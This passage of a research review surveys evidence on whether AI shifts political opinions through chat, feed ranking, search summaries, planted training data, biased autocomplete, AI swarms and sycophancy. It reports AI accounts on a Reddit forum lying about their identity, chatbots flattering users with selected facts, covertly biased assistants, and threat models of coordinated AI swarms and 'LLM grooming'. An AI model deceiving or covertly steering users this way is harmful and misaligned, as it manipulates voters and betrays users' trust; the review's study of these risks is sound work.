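Reaching voters also doesn't guarantee changing their votes. Kalla, one of the researchers behind the stealth experiment, and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections* (2018). The average effect on people's choice of candidate was about zero. Contact sometimes worked when it came long before the election, but the effect then faded. In a general election, most voters already know which party they prefer, and campaign contact seldom changes that.

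Covert influence operations have struggled to find an audience. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five of them, and as Tadepalli notes, none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and the most successful ones may have gone unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists more recent cases of AI-assisted influence and cautions that such examples don't show how effective such influence is.

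The main exception comes from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash. Their result fits the rest of the evidence, because on that forum the AI already had people's attention.

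### From voters texted to votes changed

The Wisconsin campaign can serve as a worked example. The number of votes changed is roughly

voters texted × share who reply × effect on those who reply × share of the effect left on polling day.

About 10,000 of the 1.1 million voters replied. Suppose the conversation won over 10% of them, the upper end of what the overt experiments found for candidates, and that half of this effect survived until polling day. Then

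1,100,000 × 0.009 × 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ 500 votes,

or about one for every 2,200 people texted. If only people who exchange ten or more texts are really persuaded, the number shrinks further. In NPR's report these are 10% to 20% of those who respond, which would leave between 50 and 100 votes. Taylor won easily, so neither figure would have mattered.

Even 500 votes may be too high an estimate. The same formula predicts about 900 votes from the 25,605 human conversations of 2025, assuming the effect of 7 percentage points that professional canvassers achieved in a survey experiment. Field trials of human contact suggest a number close to zero. On the other hand, persuasion may be easier in judicial races because they offer voters fewer party cues than general elections. The formula also ignores the effect of the first text. If one in 2,000 people changed their vote after just reading it, that would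 add another 550 votes, more than all the conversations together.

The difficulty of getting people to listen also affects cost estimates. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the AI's arguments costs almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of getting people to listen to them, which a better model does little to lower.

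### Does this mean the danger is small?

Tadepalli thinks the experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", with volunteers who have agreed to pay attention and who treat the AI as a trusted source. Simon likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The low response rates support both of them, and so does the stealth experiment, although weak messages mattered even more there than missing ones. Tadepalli limits his claim to direct argument and excludes cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

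Tadepalli's evidence from the midterms is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans. But polls miss for many reasons, such as who answers them and who turns out, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A half-point effect couldn't be detected given a four-point polling error. The advertisements were also one-way messages, so they are weak evidence about chatbots that converse. National Journal's *The problem with analyzing a tsunami election* (2026) makes the broader point that a landslide doesn't necessarily show what voters want beyond rejecting the losing side.

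The stealth experiment tested only one deliberately restrained instruction on one issue. A company could train its model to be more persuasive, or have it raise politics more often and argue at greater length, though more users would then notice. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. Other design choices probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers paid people to keep chatting, added features that steered them toward economics, and chose an issue on which opinions move easily. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections.

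A small effect can still matter if it applies to enough people. Suppose a million voters in a state use a chatbot that covertly favours one side of a ballot measure, and it moves support by the 1 pp estimated for the UBI payment. That is 10,000 votes, twenty times the estimate for the Wisconsin texts, because the company already has its users' attention. The 1 pp is very uncertain (from −1.6 to 3.7), so the true number could be zero or well above 30,000. A campaign would need $480,000 to $750,000 to gain 10,000 votes at Chen and colleagues' prices, if the price held at that scale. It could afford that in a close statewide race.

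Political use of chatbots is also growing, though it's hard to say how fast. In Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity was under 0.5% of all use and rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. The 2026 Election Day figure of more than 5% isn't directly comparable, because it covers a single day and only the consumer app.

The kind of use may matter more than the amount. Anthropic found that users were far more likely to want help deciding how to vote when they asked about a judicial race or a ballot measure than when they asked about a prominent contest. In such a conversation, a biased chatbot would not need to wait for an opening or limit its argument to two sentences, because the voter has asked for an answer. The voter may also have no firm opinion and will probably hear little from anyone else before filling in the ballot. The stealth experiment did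 not test this situation, so its small effect is a poor guide to what would happen there.

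## Can AI change opinions by shaping what people see and write?

A company can influence its users' opinions without arguing with them, through how it ranks the posts they read, answers their searches or finishes their sentences. Experiments have shifted opinions in all three ways. The shifts are usually smaller than those from an overt conversation with a chatbot, but these methods can affect far more people, many of whom don't notice the influence.

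Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest in *Can AI persuade us?* that the main risk may be the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, rather than the persuasive power of individual messages. If backfire is rare, indirect channels gain little by avoiding it, though this once looked like an advantage. Any advantage they have must come from something else, such as reaching more people, repeating the influence or going unnoticed.

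### Ranking posts

A social media feed starts with far more posts than anyone will read. Software predicts how likely the user is to click on, like or reply to each one, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The platform's operator can adjust the scores to move some kinds of post up and others down. This changes what users see without removing any posts, and real people may have written all of them.

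*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) tested this on X in the summer of 2024. The researchers had 1,256 Americans install a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and the researchers targeted posts with at least four.

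In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed these hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that suited the user's politics, typically about five a day. After a week, participants rated their warmth toward the opposing party from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by 2.1 points with fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 with more. Both effects are only slightly larger than their margins of error, but the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as predicted, which is more convincing than either result alone.

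Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users basically couldn't notice the reranking. Across all groups, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. How long the effect lasts is unknown, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

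Piccardi and colleagues measured affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party rather than support for any policy. They compared the size of their effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Someone whose feelings toward the other party cool by two points may still vote the same way.

### Why switching an algorithm off may show nothing

X's feed algorithm has influenced views on political issues. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), researchers paid 4,965 American users in 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved attitudes to policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations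 in a conservative direction. It made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

That is about a third of the effect Velez and colleagues found for one overt conversation about basic income, and three and a half times the effect they found for eight weeks of stealth argument. The topics differ, so the comparison is only rough. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference between these groups.

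For the other 3,800 or so participants, who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had shown people more posts from conservative activists, some people had started following those activists, and turning the algorithm off doesn't undo those follows. When the researchers reconstructed the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm, they found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

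This may explain the best-known null results in the field. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that this substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms and changed what they saw, but did not detectably change their political attitudes. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that attitudes also did not detectably change in two related experiments, one reducing content from like-minded sources and one reducing reshared posts. All of these experiments changed the feeds of people who had already been using the algorithm, possibly for years.

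There are other possible explanations. The chronological feeds in the Meta study contained more political and untrustworthy content but, on Facebook, less uncivil content, so the effects may have cancelled out. X may also have promoted conservative content more than Facebook did. The 24% of X users who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from other users. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they had no measure of personality.

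A longer experiment suggests that the effect of a changed ranking doesn't keep growing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings designed to show people more constructive posts or more reliable news. Its 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X through a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 election. An index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100.

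So months of exposure to the milder rankings had no more effect than a week of exposure in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The treatments weren't equally strong, though, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would then adapt what they post. They could adapt to a harmful ranking too.

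The platforms would have lost little by making these changes. Participants rated their experience slightly worse (by 0.038 SD). They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds more per day on X.

### AI answers

A search engine with an AI summary finds pages, chooses among them and writes a single answer. Bias can come from the company's instructions, the model's training or the pages. A one-sided summary gives people reasons for a view, which makes it close to direct argument. The selection of pages and facts influences readers more indirectly, because they don't see what the system left out.

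Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The benefit summaries moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations and the harm summaries by 0.27. Only the harm summaries clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, though this difference was clear only for harm summaries.

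That is a large effect for a few lines of text, and people see such text just after asking about the subject. But the participants hadn't chosen the question, and they saw only one page. People may also have weaker opinions about a health topic than about a party or candidate. Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI.

A chatbot's political answers can also move people against their party's position. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Republicans who used a chatbot with a liberal bias supported a conservative position less than Republicans who used a neutral chatbot. Only about 6% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion. On the liberal topics, the supposedly neutral model also moved supporters of both parties to the left, which shows how hard it is to find an unbiased baseline.

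Users also influence the answers they get. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) reports that people using conversational AI search asked more questions that fitted their existing views than people using ordinary web search did. Their attitudes did not detectably change after a short session. Asking such questions would make it harder for an operator to change users' minds but easier to keep supporters loyal.

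### Planting material for chatbots to repeat

People who don't control a chatbot can try to influence it by publishing material online. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and friendly commentators. The operators appear to be flooding the web so that language models absorb the material in training or find it when they search, a strategy researchers call "LLM grooming".

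Decent evidence supports the first steps. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found the network's content in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI developers use as training data, and signs that language models had absorbed that content. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots echoed the network's narratives about a third of the time when asked relevant questions. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had found mainstream chatbots still citing such material.

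None of this shows that readers changed their minds. The audits tested chatbots with questions the auditors chose. For planted material to change public opinion, people also have to ask about the subject, get an answer that repeats the claim, read it and believe it. Xu and colleagues' experiment covers only the last step, using summaries the researchers supplied.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users ask about a subject that the planted pages cover, a third of the answers repeat the planted claim, and each of those answers moves its reader by 0.25 SD. The average effect across all users is then

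0.01 × 0.33 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0008 SD,

or about a fortieth of the stealth effect that Velez and colleagues measured. The 1% is only a guess, and it would be higher during a crisis that had everyone asking the same question. Planted pages probably also do best on obscure subjects, where a search finds little else, and those are the subjects that few people ask about.

### Writing assistants

Autocomplete tools suggest the next few words, or a whole sentence, as a person types. A biased tool can suggest points for only one side. The writer accepts some suggestions, edits others and rejects the rest, and the finished text favors that side more than it otherwise would have. The writer's own opinion may then shift in the same direction.

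The first large experiment on this was *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023). In it, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that favoured either yes or no. The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported its favoured answer. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effects on opinion were 0.22 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one.

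Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Those who wrote fastest were the most affected, but the posts of people who took four to six minutes also leaned toward the assistant's side. Few people noticed the bias. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

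Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and other colleagues ran two more experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which participants wrote about standardized testing with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. One overt conversation about basic income had the same effect, also on a five-point scale.

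A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. So the effect depends partly on writing with the suggestions, not only on the information in them.

The second experiment measured participants' opinions weeks in advance and covered four subjects, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions.

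### How people persuade themselves

Psychologists call this self-persuasion, which means changing your mind by making the argument yourself. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations. People may adjust an opinion to fit what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may treat their own essay as evidence of what they think (self-perception). Or they may have spent ten minutes thinking about one side's points, which then come to mind more easily (biased scanning).

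The failed debriefing slightly favours biased scanning as the explanation. Someone who learns that a biased tool influenced their essay has a good excuse for what they wrote, which should ease the discomfort and make the essay weaker evidence of their real views. But the excuse doesn't make them forget the points. Williams-Ceci says the experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations.

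Interviews suggest how an AI assistant's points get into people's writing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 writers using replays of their sessions with an opinionated assistant. Its suggestions appeared after about two seconds of hesitation, often before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers then spent their effort judging and developing the suggested idea instead of looking for their own. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

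In 1,291 other sessions, writers who saw a suggestion on a topic were much more likely to cover that topic, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for the text the writers had accepted directly. Some of this may run the other way, because an assistant bases its suggestions on what the person has already written. But it could explain why, in Williams-Ceci's first experiment, even the 30% or so who accepted no suggested words moved toward the assistant's side. They could have borrowed the ideas without the wording. (People who refuse every suggestion may also differ from the rest, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than the main result.)

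Taber and Lodge thought people's views could harden when they came up with reasons for their own side. Self-persuasion with a biased writing assistant is similar, except that the assistant gets people to come up with reasons for the other side.

Hundreds of millions of people already draft or refine text with AI, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). But an assistant can only influence opinions on subjects that people write about, and most people seldom write essays on policy issues such as fracking. A biased assistant in an email program would have few chances to influence opinions, like the stealth chatbot that argued about basic income. Nobody has measured whether the shifts in opinion last beyond the session or add up over months of use.

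### If backfire is rare, what do indirect channels gain?

The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Exposure | Shift | What participants noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved up or down | 1 week | 2.1 to 2.5 points out of 100 in warmth toward the other party | 74% noticed no effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues: X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD in policy and news attitudes | They knew which feed they had |
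| Stray and colleagues: five milder rankings | Up to 6 months | 0.027 SD in affective polarization | A slightly worse experience |
| Xu and colleagues: AI search summary | One page | About 0.25 SD in attitudes | The summary was in plain view |
| Jakesch and colleagues: biased writing assistant | One short post | About 0.2 SD in attitude | 10% to 30% thought it unbalanced |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment, as Dolan reports | One short essay | Nearly half a point out of 5 | Most thought it balanced |

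People can resist an argument even when it doesn't backfire, so an indirect channel might still have some advantage if it avoids that resistance. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the transcripts of Costello and colleagues' conspiracy conversations and found that the most committed believers often dismissed the chatbot as naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows," one told it. People can't dismiss a ranking algorithm like this if they don't know it has changed.

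Avoiding resistance has a limited benefit, though. In the experiments on overt conversations, an accusation of partisan bias removed 28% of the effect and a general warning removed 48%. A channel that avoided that much resistance would be 1.4 to 1.9 times as effective (1/0.72 and 1/0.52). The stealth arguments about basic income had only a fifth of the overt effect, even on people who received them. Making the message subtle enough to go unnoticed reduced its effect by far more than avoiding this resistance would have increased it.

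Indirect influence can also backfire. In Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment, Republicans polarized after a change in what they saw. Other experiments found the opposite effect. In one that Stray and colleagues cite, Facebook users who subscribed to news from the other side became slightly less hostile to that side.

The evidence that AI influence works better when people don't notice it is weaker than it looks. Piccardi and colleagues showed that a reranking most people didn't notice can change feelings, but they had no comparison group that knew about it, so secrecy may have added nothing. In the writing experiments, the assistant was just as influential after people were warned about its bias. A warning next to each suggestion might still work, because knowing about the bias in general may not help people spot it in a particular sentence. So far, secrecy seems to do more to protect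 the operator from complaints and lost customers than to increase persuasion.

The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. If each week of a changed feed added to the effect of the last, Stray and colleagues should have found a much larger effect than they did. Gauthier and colleagues found that a short exposure led people to choose more of the same content. This may matter more, because an activist a user follows keeps posting, whereas the effect of a policy conversation with a chatbot mostly fades within a month. It is unknown whether the attitudes would last as long as the follows, because participants were still on their assigned feeds when they answered the final survey.

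Reach is the strongest advantage, although none of these experiments tested it, because the researchers recruited all the participants. Suppose a campaign texts every voter, 1% of them reply, and each conversation moves opinion by 0.36 SD. The average shift across all voters is 0.0036 SD. A feed that moved one voter in ten by 0.12 SD would produce an average shift of 0.012 SD, more than three times as much. But the 0.12 SD shift was measured in people who were new to the algorithm, and three-quarters of the X users in the study already had it on. To move them again, the company would have to change what the algorithm promotes.

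Very few operators have that kind of reach. X's owner could change the ranking for every user overnight, while the people behind Pravda have to publish millions of articles and hope a chatbot finds one when answering a question.

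## Can AI change opinions through apparent consensus, flattery and trust?

AI can also influence people through their relationships with others. A group of AI agents can make an opinion look popular, a chatbot can agree with whatever its user already thinks, and a user can trust a chatbot enough to rely on its advice. Experiments have found effects in all three cases, but many measured things like eating habits or personal conflicts. The effects on political opinion are mostly small, inconsistent or unmeasured.

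### Artificial crowds

People often treat agreement as evidence. If ten strangers recommend a restaurant, it is probably good, provided they made up their minds separately. If one person controls all ten, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single recommendation.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could exploit this on a large scale. They describe a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember past exchanges, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. The accounts could introduce a claim in many separate communities and like the posts that repeat it, until it seemed to have support across the political divide. Readers would then move toward what they took to be the majority view.

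This is a forecast, and the article says it depends on conditions such as how platforms rank posts and check accounts. The main precedent it cites with measured effects is Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back such operations. They may be right, but cheaper posts don't guarantee more readers, and covert operations have usually struggled to attract readers.

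Small laboratory experiments show that a group of AI agents can have more influence than one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which presented the same arguments in each condition. Groups shifted opinions more than a single agent did. But five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent condition moved away from the agents' position. With only about 30 people per condition, that could be chance, but it could also mean that too much group pressure pushes people away.

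Lee and Lee (2026) used questions closer to politics in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*. Their 127 participants chatted with three agents over four rounds, once about a factual statement and once about a question of values, such as a policy preference. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant from the start. In another, two agreed with the participant and one dissented. The third began the same way, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

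On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest, by 0.68 to 1.06 SD more than the gradual switch did. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Agreement probably counts for more on facts because other people's judgement is better evidence of what is true than of what one should want. But the experiment can't show how much the agreement itself contributed, because participants who faced three opponents also read more opposing arguments.

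In written comments, some participants said that the agents sounded scripted, that they suspected coordination, and that they held their original views more firmly. These comments don't establish an average backfire, but they suggest that a swarm would need to sound like independent people to be persuasive. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people similarly resisted wording they thought an AI had produced. This resistance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group, although people were then least satisfied with what the group had agreed on.

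### An AI that gives in, and one that holds out

An AI can also act as a fellow listener. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people in Japan, 120 in each of four conditions. A persuader agent spent five turns encouraging them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three conditions, a second agent called Yuu joined as a listener and at first raised doubts. Yuu began agreeing with the persuader in the third turn in two of these conditions, and stayed doubtful throughout the other. Some participants also had a short, friendly chat with Yuu before the persuasion began.

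People's acceptance of the advice rose sharply in the turn when Yuu gave in. By the end, those who had chatted with Yuu and then watched it give in had changed their attitude by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than those whose Yuu held out.

The results are less impressive when compared with the control group, which had no Yuu. Participants moved 0.36 points less than the control group when Yuu held out. They moved about 0.27 points more when Yuu gave in after a friendly chat, and about 0.16 points less when it gave in without the chat. Only the first difference was statistically significant. So a peer who held out clearly weakened the persuasion, but one who gave in may not have strengthened it. This could be because participants who heard Yuu's early doubts started out less receptive than the control group.

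If political opinions respond in the same way, a few visible sceptics might undo much of a fake crowd's effect. Someone running a fake crowd could also use this to protect a position from an opponent's campaign, by supplying accounts that appear to consider the opponent's arguments and remain unconvinced.

A crowd's influence might last longer if it changes whom people listen to. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes small experimental networks that contained an AI account with accurate beliefs. About 70% of participants with access to the account followed it at least once, and they also tended to follow people whose views were close to the AI's. X's algorithm similarly led users to follow conservative activists. The beliefs of people who followed the AI account became more accurate, but this doesn't show that following it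 was the cause, because these people may already have been more open to its views.

In the experiments by Song and by Sasaki, participants knew they were dealing with AI agents and gave their final answers straight away. A covert swarm could be more convincing because readers would take its members for independent people. None of these experiments tested covert swarms on political opinions or checked whether the effect lasted beyond the session. There is therefore a plausible way for such swarms to change political opinions, but that effect has not been measured.

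### Chatbots that agree too much

Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users or praise them whether or not the users are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict and repair it. The exchange also made them more convinced that they had been in the right, according to the study's 2025 preprint.

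The best evidence on political attitudes comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group's chatbot affirmed their views on gun control, another's questioned those views, and a third group's had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

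*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an affirming chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, and a chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

This leaves people more committed to the view they started with, as the backfire effect was supposed to, but it isn't a backfire effect because nobody gave the first group a counterargument. The failed replications make it less likely that arguing with people polarizes them, but they don't rule out that agreeing with people does.

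The direction of the shift matters for a threat model. If gun control supporters and opponents each moved 2.68 points further toward their own side, the two groups would be about 5.4 points further apart and the average opinion would stay the same. An operator who wants to pass a law gains little from that, but one who wants to keep supporters loyal or deepen a country's divisions could gain more.

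The third experiment separated the effects of validation and information. When chatbots supplied facts, people held more extreme attitudes after talking to the affirming one than to the disagreeing one. There was no such difference when the chatbots validated or disagreed without giving facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the selected facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes. Sycophancy is therefore close to direct argument, except that the chatbot argues for what the user already believes.

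### Why selected facts raise confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a careful reasoner. The chatbot chooses examples that fit the person's belief, and the person mistakes them for a fair sample of the world.

Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that 90% or 45% of a mayor's projects have failed. She tells a chatbot she suspects most failed, and it describes three failures. If she treats these as a random sample, each is twice as likely at the 90% rate as at the 45% rate (0.90 / 0.45 = 2). Together they multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, raising her confidence in the 90% rate from 50% to 8/9, or about 89%. But a chatbot looking for failures would have found three at either rate, so her confidence should have stayed at 50%. The examples may all be true, and because they support her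 suspicion, she has no reason to argue back.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a puzzle in which people try to guess the rule behind number sequences. Users of an ordinary chatbot became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third. The chatbot behaved much like one the researchers had told to give only examples that confirmed the user's guess. People who instead saw random sequences that fitted the true rule encountered numbers that contradicted their guess.

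Users may be less likely to notice bias in a chatbot that agrees with them than in one that disagrees or openly tries to persuade them. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. In the basic income experiment, overt persuasion made people much more likely to call the chatbot biased.

### Does ordinary flattery polarize people?

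A larger experiment found that a mildly sycophantic chatbot brought people closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which ranged from investing money to supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some talked to a chatbot before deciding, and others decided without one.

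The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer in opinion after chatting with it than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the opposite. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought opinions together less, but still didn't push them apart compared with no chat.

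One explanation is that users expect flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and objections that come with it. It fits this explanation that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did. The decisions were also new to most participants, and a leaning formed a minute earlier is easier to give up than a long-held view on guns or abortion.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Rathje and colleagues found a rise in extremity only when they told the chatbot to affirm people, and their unmodified chatbot had no significant effect. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their ordinary chatbot with 102 other models and found it about as sycophantic as the average, with no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. A company could still make its model more agreeable, deliberately or by accident.

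*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on whether a chatbot's agreement matters even on issues people care about. In the experiment, 1,983 American partisans each chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Attitudes were no more extreme after agreement than after disagreement. Every participant had a conversation, so all four versions of the chatbot could have moved people by a similar amount, but the experiment should have detected a large difference between them.

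The conversations did change how people felt about the parties. Talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them reduced participants' affective polarization by 5.3 points, or about 11% of its starting level, compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them. This difference was no longer detectable when participants answered again at least four weeks later.

Flattery may also help persuade people to take a particular side. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Biased information strongly affected attitudes to the system, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about the system, so flattery may matter most on questions people know little about.

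### Trust from repeated use

People who talk to a chatbot every day may come to see it as a trusted adviser. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another knew the person's answers to a long survey, and the third had no personal information.

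Participants felt closer to all three versions of the chatbot as the days passed and rated them as more competent and useful. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first and fifth. It rose no faster when the chatbot had more information about the person. This fits the small effect of personalization in the political persuasion experiments and suggests that closeness comes mainly from use.

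After the first session, participants using either personalized version were less willing to take its advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. The version with a memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalize may have caused this, rather than any knowledge of the user. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group. After the last session, people who had used the version with a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions in a separate task, but no more of its impossible ones. This result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

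Sycophancy can speed up this kind of dependence. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported being slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others.

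They did not become more certain of their views than people who used the neutral chatbot, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. So the rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found after one political conversation may not grow with repeated use, at least on personal matters. Neither longitudinal study reported effects on political opinions.

People may still choose a flattering chatbot. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 55% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked a chatbot less when it was more sycophantic. But the ordinary version was already fairly agreeable, so users may want some flattery and tire of too much.

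### Does trust make later arguments stronger?

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) draws on theories in which trust leads both to persuasion and to reliance, meaning that a person acts on advice. But one can occur without the other. For example, someone may follow a chatbot's tips about a difficult colleague every week and still ignore its views on taxes.

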